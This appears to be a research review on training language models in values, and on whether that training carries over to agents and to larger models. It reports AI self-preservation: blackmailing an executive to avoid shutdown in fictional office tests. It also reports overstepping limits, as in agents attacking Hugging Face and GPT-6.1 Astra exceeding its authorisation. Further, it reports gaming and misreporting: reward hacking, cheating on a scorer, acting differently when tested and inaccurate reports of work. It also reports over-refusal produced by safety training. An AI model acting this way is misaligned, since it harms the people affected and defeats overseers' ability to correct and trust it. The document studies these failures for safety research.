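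Describing a rule also worked less well than showing examples of it. In another test, the fine-tuning demonstrated five of the charter's clauses and left out two. Midtraining on the whole charter raised compliance with the two missing clauses from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller Gemma model. The gains shrank when the midtraining documents described those clauses without showing anyone following them. A model that has learned a constitution's text therefore may not follow every clause.

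Even training unrelated to the norm can weaken it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that their documents' advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar problem in a model about the size of o4-mini that had been trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving well. After further training on reasoning tasks, it did no better overall on agentic evaluations than a model trained on documents about AI systems behaving badly. But the documents told stories instead of explaining a spec, and no alignment fine-tuning followed, so OpenAI tested only part of Li and colleagues' method.

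Google DeepMind researchers had more success when they adapted the full method to Gemini 3 Flash. Fine-tuning improved behaviour to some degree on all their safety tests, and midtraining did so on most, but they spent weeks without positive results from midtraining. Their early models could list the desired traits before they reliably acted on them.

The examples could also teach the wrong lesson even when each one looked reasonable. The researchers wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they wrote many conversations in which it did. Gemini then began asking for clarification about everything, including "What is 1+1?". The researchers suspect that a document works better when it explains how to weigh traits against each other and when not to follow them, though they didn't test this separately.

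### What experiments can decide about a constitution

If a hospital knows how it wants a model to handle refusals, it can write its policy in several ways, train a small model on each version and compare the results. These tests can show whether including a reason prevents a misreading or whether a clause needs more examples, but not whether the hospital chose the right behaviour.

These experiments can't show whose principles a model should follow. In the cheese experiment, the same method trained one model to value affordability and another to favour America. Khursheed and colleagues note that their recipe "could make a model favor any country". Bai and colleagues said they had chosen their principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and thought a wider group of people should revise them. OpenAI now collects public feedback on its document, although its own staff approve the final changes.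 It also argues that greater intelligence won't settle these choices, because intelligence doesn't determine which trade-offs between values a model should make.

Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's constitution, is more hopeful about agreement. In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), she accepts that people disagree about ethics but says that they have a lot in common across cultures. For instance, they dislike being manipulated and like others to look out for them "without being paternalistic".

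She is probably right that most people would endorse these norms, but they may rank them differently, and what happens to the patient who refuses her pill depends on the ranking. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that language models lean towards American values even when Chinese companies make them and people question them in Chinese. It suggests that training models to be harmless may contribute, because American participants rated statements about care above all others, while Chinese participants gave them only average ratings. Training that stresses avoiding harm above other principles can therefore give a model one society's priorities, even though the principle itself is uncontroversial.

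Publishing a constitution lets outsiders dispute such choices, but only if they can understand it. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, criticises Anthropic for assuming the public wouldn't be interested in the details, and thinks it should have written a more accessible version. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, wants developers to also report how closely their models follow the published documents. This seems essential, because Baines and colleagues' model could praise its charter while choosing profit.

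Experiments also can't show that the reasons in a constitution are good. A model that avoids harm to protect America's reputation could pass the same tests as one that cares about the victims. Researchers could tell the two apart with cases in which secret harm would serve American interests. A bad result might persuade people to reject reputation as a reason, but they would need a moral view of their own to call the result bad. Similarly, Li and colleagues' passages on impermanence may have helped make their models safer, but that doesn't show that an AI system ought to accept its replacement calmly.

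## Does moral training carry over to new settings and to autonomous action?

A language model that gives good moral answers in conversation may behave differently once it can act. Companies now use these models as agents that read files, send e-mails and run programs. Moral training has mostly consisted of conversations, so it has to carry over to new situations and to greater autonomy at the same time.

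### Blackmail in a fictional office

The office scenarios that Li, Wichers and colleagues used to test midtraining resemble those in *Agentic Misalignment*, which Aengus Lynch and colleagues published in 2025. In one such scenario, a model handles a company's e-mail and has instructions to serve American interests, but nobody has asked it to do anything harmful. It learns from the messages that the company is about to shut it down and that Kyle, who is in charge of the shutdown, is having an affair. The model can accept the decision or threaten to expose Kyle unless he cancels the shutdown.

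*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) reports that agents from all the leading developers resorted to blackmail, and that the highest rate was 96% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action in 22% of Anthropic's own tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

The models seem to misbehave even when they recognise blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes one that noted that using the affair could count as blackmail, called this an ethical grey area, and decided to act anyway because a shutdown would stop it from serving American interests.

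These percentages come from a scenario in which the researchers invented the company, gave the model a strong goal and put a harmful way of achieving it within easy reach. Very few real mailboxes contain both a plan to delete the agent that reads them and a secret about the person who will delete it, so the percentages aren't estimates of how often agents blackmail people in real offices.

Kutasov and colleagues think that models read such a prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and then behave as AI characters in fiction often do. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the agent had a name other than Claude. The rate may therefore partly reflect how the model expects a fictional AI to behave. But a model that mistakes an invented office for a story could also mistake a real office for one, and its threat would then reach a real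 person. A low rate isn't fully reassuring either, since the model may have recognised that it was in a test.

### Saying and doing

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a model's answers are a poor guide to what it will do as an agent. They criticise "questionnaire-style" tests, which describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model to judge an act or say what it would do. ETHICS, the dataset that supplied some of Delphi's training, is one of their examples. In an agent, the model works inside a scaffold, which is software that feeds it information, stores its memories and turns its outputs into actions. Anyone who judges an agent's safety from a questionnaire has to make two assumptions:

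- **Scaffold-generalization.** The model's answers about described situations match what it would do in real ones when it has a scaffold.
- **Situation-generalization.** The model's behaviour carries over across the real situations in which people will use it.

They focus on scaffold-generalization because they think researchers have neglected it. In one of their examples, a model could secretly copy itself to avoid being replaced. On a questionnaire, the model reads that it will be replaced tomorrow and that it could copy itself, then answers whether it would. An agent in the same position would receive lunch plans, a fire safety policy, gossip about a rival company and an e-mail that mentions an update. It would have to work out that the update meant its replacement, and nobody would suggest that it copy itself.

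A care agent would have a similar problem when a patient refuses her medicine. A questionnaire would include the refusal as a stated fact, but the agent might have to infer it from an overdue dose, a message from a busy nurse and a few mumbled words from the patient. Agents also act in many small steps, each of which may look harmless, and adjust their plans as they see the results. Unlike a single question, the scaffold may prompt them to plan ahead or remind them of earlier events.

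Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's best evidence comes from studies in which models usually refused harmful requests in conversation but often carried out the same requests as agents. Models in the android game also often chose differently than they did in a written summary. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite evidence about ability rather than conduct. For example, a simple scaffold raised success on a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. Such results show that agents can do more than plain models, but not that they are less honest.

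They accept that their evidence is preliminary and that scaffold-generalization is an open empirical question. Under their argument, questionnaires could still measure how a model behaves in chat, or how well it predicts people's moral judgements.

They think moral training has the same weakness as moral testing. The usual methods, including constitutional AI, train models on written answers to short prompts, so developers have to assume the training will carry over to agents and real situations. Training the model inside a scaffold would help, but customers can build scaffolds the developer has never seen.

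A 2025 study of reward hacking by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues shows how the assumption that training carries over to new settings can fail. They gave models information about reward hacks, then trained them on tasks where cheating earned a reward. The models learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage safety work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young report that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback then made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks, so a developer who ran only the chat tests would have thought the problem was gone.

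### Why Claude 4 models chose blackmail

At Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues studied how to prevent such failures after the Claude 4 models chose blackmail in tests. They considered three explanations: training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded blackmail, training on other tasks might have encouraged it, or the training in good behaviour might not have covered such cases.

They now favour the third explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in helpful, honest and harmless behaviour consisted of conversations without tools, which had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat. In an agentic test, however, the models had little relevant training, so they reverted to patterns learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous machines.

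Several experiments fit this account. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced harmful actions, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In another experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions to training conversations about harmful requests and made the accompanying instructions more varied. The tools were never useful for the request, yet the model improved faster on the agentic tests.

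These results show that filling the gap helps, but not that the gap caused the problem. Kutasov and colleagues also point out that misbehaviour kept falling during further reinforcement learning, which suggests that this training wasn't encouraging it. Those runs used only tasks meant to teach harmlessness, so they are decent evidence that moral training didn't reward blackmail, but much weaker evidence about training on coding or other work.

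### Refusals, reasons and advice

The researchers first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on near-copies of the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant had a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant didn't act unethically. Training on these reduced the rate of harmful actions only from 22% to 15%.

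They then changed how the assistant refused. While Claude wrote the responses, they gave it an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about its role, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They removed the instruction before training, so the model learned from the responses alone. In one response, the assistant recognises that changing performance data would mean falsifying records, and plans to object openly to an unfair decision instead. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set reduced it to about 1%.

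In the third set, the user faces the dilemma rather than the AI. She could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and she asks the assistant for advice. The assistant gives a thoughtful answer based on Claude's constitution. In one example, someone who protects a power grid from hackers asks how much of the network an automatic defence should be able to affect without human approval. The assistant declines to name a number, suggests faster ways to get approval, and says that operations staff and company leaders should share the decision.

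| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Refusals in near-copies of the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice therefore did as well as a set of near-copies about 28 times its size. The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* gives the rate as zero, but the detailed results imply about 1%. When the researchers left out the last step in preparing the advice, the rate was 19%, which they describe as a nineteenfold difference. A 1% rate is very good in this test, but it would be far too high for an agent that often had the chance to blackmail someone.

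In the omitted step, Claude reread each answer beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it to fit better. Without this rewriting, advice on the same subjects barely helped. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that showing a model good behaviour is often not enough, and that it should also learn why the behaviour is good.

Their results support this, but they don't separate the effect of the reasons from the effects of everything else that changed. The most effective extra instruction told Claude to be transparent, follow established rules and defer to humans, so the improved refusals probably contained more of these values as well as more reasoning. The advice was also closer to the test in subject than in form. The researchers generated it by first describing the behaviour that worried them, a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests. The experiment shows that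 lessons about this temptation can carry over from advice to action, but it doesn't show that advice about, say, loyalty to a friend would have done the same.

Even so, this result is a serious exception to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's pessimism about training in conversation. But it doesn't make a model's advice a good test of its conduct. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and revised the training advice itself, using the constitution, yet without the extra training it took harmful actions in 22% of the tests. It could already explain what a person in a difficult position should do, but it reliably acted that way only after being trained on its own explanations.

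In a separate set of experiments, documents about the constitution combined with stories about admirable AIs also reduced the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%. Models that could recall the constitution better tended to blackmail less, so they seem to have learned more than the wording. But the model still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe. It had apparently not fully taken on the character the documents described.

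### When training copies the test

A developer can get a good score on a test by training a model on many near-copies of its scenarios. Anthropic used such scenarios in training Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to near zero, but according to Kutasov and colleagues, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models in situations unlike its training.

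The near-zero score accurately measured blackmail in that kind of scenario, but the researchers had wanted it to indicate whether the model would do harm when harm served its goals. After training on near-copies of the scenario, the score no longer indicated this. A care home would have the same problem if it taught a robot to respect refusals in the ten rooms where an inspector always tests it. The inspector's report would improve, but the home would lose its best way to find out how the robot behaves in the other rooms.

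Sonnet 4.5 differed from the later models in many ways, so comparing the released models can't isolate the effect of this training. A more controlled experiment had a similar result. The researchers ran a broader automated assessment on versions of Claude Sonnet 4 trained on near-copies or on advice. The version trained on 3 million tokens of advice scored best overall on misaligned behaviour, ahead of even the version trained on the large set of near-copies.

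Kutasov and colleagues don't object to training on a test when the fault is narrow, such as a weakness to one trick. They treat blackmail as a symptom of something broader, so they prefer to keep the blackmail test out of training and see whether the model does better on it anyway. Even a score of zero, which Opus 4.5 achieved, applies only to the scenarios in the test. They also doubt that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating.

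### Bad lessons that spread

Moral training often carries over less than its designers hope, but some narrow training affects behavior much more widely than intended. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code could make it praise dictators and recommend crimes when answering questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

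*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in which researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, and the broad effect largely disappeared. The model's wider behaviour seems to have depended on the apparent intention behind the code. In the cheese experiment, the explanation around the examples also affected what models learned from them.

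*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) notes that other researchers have reproduced the effect with bad medical advice and examples of reward hacking. It also appears in models of different sizes and families, but not always in the same form. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tend to make harmful recommendations.

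Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that a model has already learned to imitate many kinds of character from ordinary text, and bad examples bring out a malicious one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that four unrelated kinds of training used a shared pattern of internal activity, which existed before fine-tuning. Blocking this pattern during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of cases.

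*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow training erodes the model's earlier safety training. If adding a pattern produces misalignment, that is good evidence that the pattern can cause it, though erosion might still contribute in other models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* calls the question open because researchers have tested their explanations on different models and data.

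The experiments may also exaggerate the danger. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites an objection by Minder and colleagues that training on narrow data alone is unlike a developer's full training, and that researchers should mix in harmless examples. This is a fair criticism of fine-tuning only on insecure code, but it applies less to the reward-hacking study, since models can discover how to cheat during ordinary reinforcement learning. A company that rewarded a care agent for getting reluctant patients to swallow pills could therefore also change how the agent behaves outside patient care.

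### Good lessons that spread

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good behaviour can spread in the same way. They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction, and twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering. A language model wrote difficult conversations that each combined a trait with a domain. For example, a conversation about health might test whether a model plans for risks when a patient is coming off a medicine. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response.

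The researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with these conversations and rewarded the model for showing the traits. A comparison model received the same amount of training, all of the usual kind. In a second experiment, the replacement conversations were all about health.

| Special training | Tests | Tests where the model did better | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve domains | 53 tests of alignment, safety and health | 44 | 9.1 points |
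| Health only | 19 tests on other subjects | 17 | 11.3 points |

The two averages come from different tests, so they don't show that training on health alone works better. The health-only result is still more striking, because a model trained to behave well in conversations about health also cheated less on impossible coding tasks. Its score for avoiding such cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400, and it deceived less in its written reasoning. Training on other subjects also carried over to health, as a model whose special training left out health and science improved on health tests.

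The improvement depended on what the researchers rewarded. When they used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model did not do significantly better than the comparison model on any of ten representative tests. Rewarding the traits improved scores on seven of the ten. As with the insecure code, the behaviour that the training encouraged mattered more than its subject.

Some of the gain came from refusing more requests. The model trained in all twelve domains refused 23.9% of the requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model. Its refusal rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations, and from 7% to 40% in a test about users who depend on the model emotionally. Those refusals might not benefit a lonely patient.

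Jagadeesh and colleagues reply that the model also did better on questions that neither model refused. It improved on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of the 20 tests measured traits it had trained on, and the average gain on the other thirteen was about 0.06. The gain was practically zero on the tests of scheming and of deception in written reasoning. Refusing may well be the right response to a request to deceive somebody, but a company that wants an agent to do a job honestly needs more than refusals.

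The evidence on autonomy is mixed. The model became less deceptive when using tools, though the researchers hadn't rewarded good behaviour during tool use. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubted this kind of transfer would happen. Yet the model's misbehaviour rate in a demanding version of this test fell only from 91.3% to 67.8%. Gains were also smaller on tests drawn from real users' conversations, where the model did better on 14 of 16 tests but by an average of only 3.6 points.

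Finally, the researchers tried to undo the training by fine-tuning the model to give bad medical advice. For comparison, they did the same to a model that hadn't yet gone through reinforcement learning. The table shows how far each model's scores fell.

| Test | Model before reinforcement learning | Model trained on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, a test of medical answers | −0.35 | −0.31 |
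| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | −0.27 | −0.16 |

The first model clearly shows emergent misalignment. On two of the three wider tests, training on bad medical advice damaged its behaviour on other subjects at least as much as it damaged its medical answers. The second model learned to give bad medical advice almost as thoroughly, but much less of the damage spread to other subjects. The beneficial training may have protected it, or the protection may have come from reinforcement learning in general, which the comparison model had not received. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which.

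### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cyber-security test and attacked Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, examines the agents' motives. About 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group to cheat and because they were inclined to help their peers. The investigators relied heavily on an AI model to read the records, and warn that it may have described the agents too charitably. If their account is right, these agents recognised that an act was wrong and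 did it anyway, like the model that chose blackmail.

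## Do results on weaker models hold for stronger ones?

Training on ethical advice almost ended Claude Sonnet 4's harmful actions in the office tests, but developers have since released much stronger models. How much such a result helps them depends on whether the method works on larger models, whether people can teach a system more capable than themselves, and whether tests stay informative once models recognise that they are being tested. These questions can have different answers, since a method could work equally well on every model even if the tests meant to show this became unreliable.

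### One method, several sizes

Researchers usually give a model's size as its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Size is only a rough guide to capability, since a new small model can outperform an older large one. Few studies from 2025 and 2026 test the same method of teaching values on models of several sizes. The cheese experiment's result held on a model more than ten times larger, but other results changed with size.

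In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried teaching values unusually early, during pretraining, when models first learn from ordinary text. They had a language model, guided by a constitution, write short first-person reflections on about 10% of that text. They trained some models on the reflections from the start of pretraining and others only near the end, then fine-tuned them all in the same way.

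The researchers did this with a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens and a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion. They tested both on moral dilemmas that the training hadn't targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and has to either report them or hide them so that patients can keep taking the drug. The table shows how many percentage points better the models did when they read the reflections from the beginning of training instead of near the end.

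| Test | 1.7 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding risky choices in moral dilemmas | about 4 | 19 |
| Hard questions about the constitution | about 7 | 14 |

In the smaller experiment, all the methods did about equally well on the dilemmas, so someone who ran only that experiment might have dropped the idea. But the larger model was also trained on five times as much text, so its different result could be due to the extra training instead of its size. An early start also didn't help either model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Both models are tiny by commercial standards, and Minder and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold at commercial scale.

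A method can also work at one model size but be unreliable at larger and smaller ones. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to contain bad behaviour, a slightly different aim from teaching a value. They invented a word for a mode in which an AI is allowed to misbehave, and trained a model on documents about it. Then they trained the model to give dangerous advice while telling it that it was in this mode, hoping it would behave well the rest of the time.

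This partly worked on a model with 120 billion parameters. Outside the special mode, the model misbehaved in 17% of cases on tests unrelated to the advice, compared with 41% for a model that had the same instructions but hadn't read the documents. The benefit didn't carry over reliably to models from the same family with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the method is sensitive to its training settings. If so, adjusting them might make it work at other sizes, but a developer who has to search for new settings each time learns much less from the first success. A simpler method, which instructs the model to give harmful advice during that training, did at least as well.

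Tests on small models can also miss a danger. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compares emergent misalignment in 13 models after training on insecure code. Larger models generally deteriorated more, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and damage. Models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters hardly changed, while the worst affected had 671 billion. The models differ in more than size, and the trend comes mainly from those above 200 billion parameters. But the paper also cites a comparison within one model family, where bad medical data made a 32-billion-parameter model misaligned in about 42% of cases and an 8-billion-parameter model in at most 9%. A developer who tested a suspicious dataset only on a small model could easily conclude that it was safe.

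The relationships between values may be more stable. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four models to follow single values from Anthropic's constitution and measured how this affected their other values. Two of the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and two had 30 or 32 billion. For each value, they also recorded how a model's internal activity differed between answers that supported the value and answers that opposed it.

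Values with similar patterns of activity tended to rise and fall together in training, though the correlation was only 0.45 even with the best methods. The similarities between values were nearly the same in small and large models of one family, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.93. A developer might therefore use a small model to guess which values in a constitution will support each other. These correlations don't measure how strongly training affects models of each size, so the developer would still have to test the large model's behaviour.

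### Fixes found by automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes the broadest attempt to move fixes from small models to larger ones. AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, trying to reduce ten faults one at a time. Some of these faults, such as deception, privacy violations and social bias, break familiar moral norms. Others, such as inventing facts, have more to do with reliability.

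For each fault, five agents proposed training methods and tried them on an open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Every attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents saw scores from three to five benchmarks but never saw the test questions, and they didn't know about a further benchmark that the researchers kept back. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. Each score was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method had closed:

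share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary, and improved results on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. Chen and colleagues then applied one leading method for each fault to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the improvement persisted every time.

The researchers had used hidden-benchmark scores to choose which methods to try on larger models, which made that benchmark a less independent check. So they also used Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios and questions another over several turns. On these audits too, the larger models did at least as well as they had before training. This is good evidence that fixes can still work after a modest increase in model size. But even the largest possible increase, from 7 billion parameters to 4.7 times that number,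 would reach only about 33 billion, and commercial developers need fixes that work across much bigger increases.

The variety of benchmarks mattered a lot. When agents worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it processes, their best method closed 70.9% of the distance on that benchmark. The same method closed only 2.0% on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). Such a fix would have failed on a different test of the same small model, before anyone tried it on a larger one.

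Chen and colleagues also ran agents on models of 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, and had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. The agents searched for new fixes in each case, so the results don't show that fixes from small models transfer. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the distance to a perfect audit score. The released Opus 4.8, with its full training, closed 72%.

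Sonnet 5 is only slightly weaker than the other model, scoring 156 against 158 on an index of general capability. It also chose the best of many attempts using the same audit that produced the final score, which probably inflated the result. The researchers didn't test whether the improvement would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, and the trading-ship and animal-welfare experiments showed that later training can easily undo a moral lesson.

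### Weak teachers and strong students

Sonnet 5 had an audit to tell it whether Opus was improving. A harder problem is to supervise a stronger model when the supervisor's own judgements are the only guide. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed studying this by using a weak model in place of the human supervisor. The weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model trains on the labels. They called it weak-to-strong generalization when the student did better than its teacher, which it usually did. They measured success by how much of the possible improvement the student achieved:

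performance gap recovered = (weak-taught strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

The strong ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the weak model scores 60, the strong model scores 70 after training on the weak model's labels, and the ceiling is 80. The strong model has recovered (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 50% of the gap. A result of 0% means the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 100% means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

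A student model can outperform the teacher that labeled its training data because it has already learned a lot about the subject. If the teacher's mistakes are random, the simplest pattern in the labels may still be the correct one, and the student can learn it. But if the teacher always makes the same kind of mistake, the student can learn that mistake as part of the pattern.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways to do this. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, the student had 4 billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days. The agents could submit predictions for scoring any number of times, so they may have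 partly fitted their methods to that test.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that, on other tasks, the best method recovered 94% of the gap on maths but only 47% on code. The second-best recovered 75% on maths but made results worse on code, where it relied on guesses the untrained student was bad at making.

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's normal training system. The method improved performance by half a point, which could easily have been chance. In Anthropic's summary, this is the agents' most effective method, but the one described in the technical account had recovered 78% of the gap on the small models. Either way, a method that did very well on a 4-billion-parameter student did almost nothing for a commercial model. The researchers think they may have drawn out Sonnet 4's preferences badly, which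 a better technique could fix. They also say the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work on.

### Moral questions and the missing ceiling

The formula needs correct labels to set its strong ceiling. Maths problems have them, but the labels for chat answers record what people preferred. Recovering 97% of the gap on chat answers therefore means predicting those preferences almost as well as a model trained on them directly. If the people who supplied the labels shared a prejudice, a student that learned it would score better than one that did not.

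Suppose a weak model is used to train a stronger one to respond when patients refuse medicine, and the weak model labels every refusal by a patient with dementia as confusion. The stronger model sometimes accepts a refusal anyway. It may be responding to the patient's good reason, or training may have made it favour whatever keeps the ward quiet. Deciding which model was right would require someone to judge the cases, whereas a maths answer could be checked. This is a problem because the experiment is meant to study supervision that we expect to need where our own judgement falls short.

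A hospital could still use its ethics committee's decisions as the ceiling. But as with sandwiching, it would learn little from the result about questions that have no recognised experts.

Anthropic acknowledges that much alignment research is "fuzzier" than weak-to-strong supervision, which it chose because the task is "crisp", with a single score to improve. It hopes that methods found on crisp tasks could train models to evaluate fuzzy ones. The best method already lost half its benefit between chat and code, so this hope needs much more evidence before anyone relies on it for moral judgement.

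Even on tasks with clear right answers, the agents found ways to score well without learning from the teacher. In maths, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and had the student choose it. The researchers disqualified the trick because they could see that it bypassed the teacher. A student that had learned to give the most common moral verdict might be much harder to catch, because that verdict is often right.

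### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which may change how it behaves. Suppose p is the share of test cases in which a model recognises the test. The rate of harmful behaviour that testers measure is then

measured rate = p × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − p) × (rate when it doesn't)

A hypothetical model never does harm when it recognises a test, but does harm in 10% of other cases. Testers would measure a harm rate of 9.8% if it recognised 2% of the tests, and 1% if it recognised 90%. The model would appear to have become about ten times safer, although its treatment of real people would be unchanged.

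This makes weak and strong models hard to compare, because a stronger model will probably be better at noticing that an office is fictional. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. They also found evidence that models were less likely to act covertly when they recognised a test. In the invented example, a rise of that size would lower the measured rate from 9.8% to 7.9%, and a developer could mistake this small drop for the effect of moral training. A single run can't show how fast awareness grows in general.

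Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse, as Kutasov and colleagues suspected happened when Claude thought the office scenario was fictional. Testers therefore can't correct a score by assuming that the true rate of bad behaviour is higher. They would need to know how the model behaves when it thinks it is being tested and when it doesn't. Usually they can judge what it thinks only from its written reasoning, and a model may suspect a test without writing so.

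Chen and colleagues dealt with part of this problem in their work on larger models by rejecting any training method that increased signs of evaluation awareness, so that a method couldn't succeed just by making the model better at spotting tests. But the rule compares each model with its own starting point, so it doesn't remove awareness that was already there. Anthropic has also tried to make the audits harder to recognise. In January 2026 it released a version of Petri with more realistic scenarios, and in March it published a measure of how easily someone can distinguish Petri's coding audits from real use.

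Scores can also improve because a method makes the model refuse too many harmless requests. In the search on the 32-billion-parameter model, the best accepted method scored 21.61, while a rejected method with this fault scored 48.02. Of the 73 rejections in that search, 69 involved the same fault. Without a separate check on refusals, the researchers would have picked a much less helpful model and reported more than twice the progress.

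### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI's own tests led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In some tests the new model didn't accurately report what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

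Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal's account, says the model had improved in other ways, handling complex tasks better and stopping early less often. But it could continue without asking permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools even when this could be unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its limits against letting it push through obstacles. A care agent that never gives up on a task would have the same problem when a patient refuses.

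Here a more capable model clearly behaved worse than its predecessor. OpenAI could not have relied on the predecessor's results, and other developers shouldn't rely on old results when they release a successor. The case also shows that tests of very capable models can still reveal serious faults. Evaluation awareness is a weaker objection to this bad result than to a good one, since a model trying to look safe would hardly have failed in this way, though it could have misread the tests as a game.

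The failure doesn't show that moral training stops working as models grow. The published accounts omit how OpenAI trained the two models and whether it used the same methods on both. The new model may have become less careful because its training rewarded finishing tasks, in which case a smaller model with the same rewards might have gone wrong too. The accounts also omit how often the model overstepped. Because OpenAI withheld the model, nobody can compare its test results with its behaviour in public use.

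OpenAI plans to investigate what caused the regression. If the cause is a reward for persistence, researchers could train small models with and without that reward and see whether the same fault appears. If it does, they could use the small models to look for a remedy with less compute, but they would then have to test it on a model as capable as the one that failed.

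## The dispute over what tests on weak systems can show

After GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests, OpenAI could withhold it, look for the fault and try again. Some researchers expect developers to eventually build a system that nobody can withhold or correct. They doubt that tests on weaker systems could ever show such a system to be safe.

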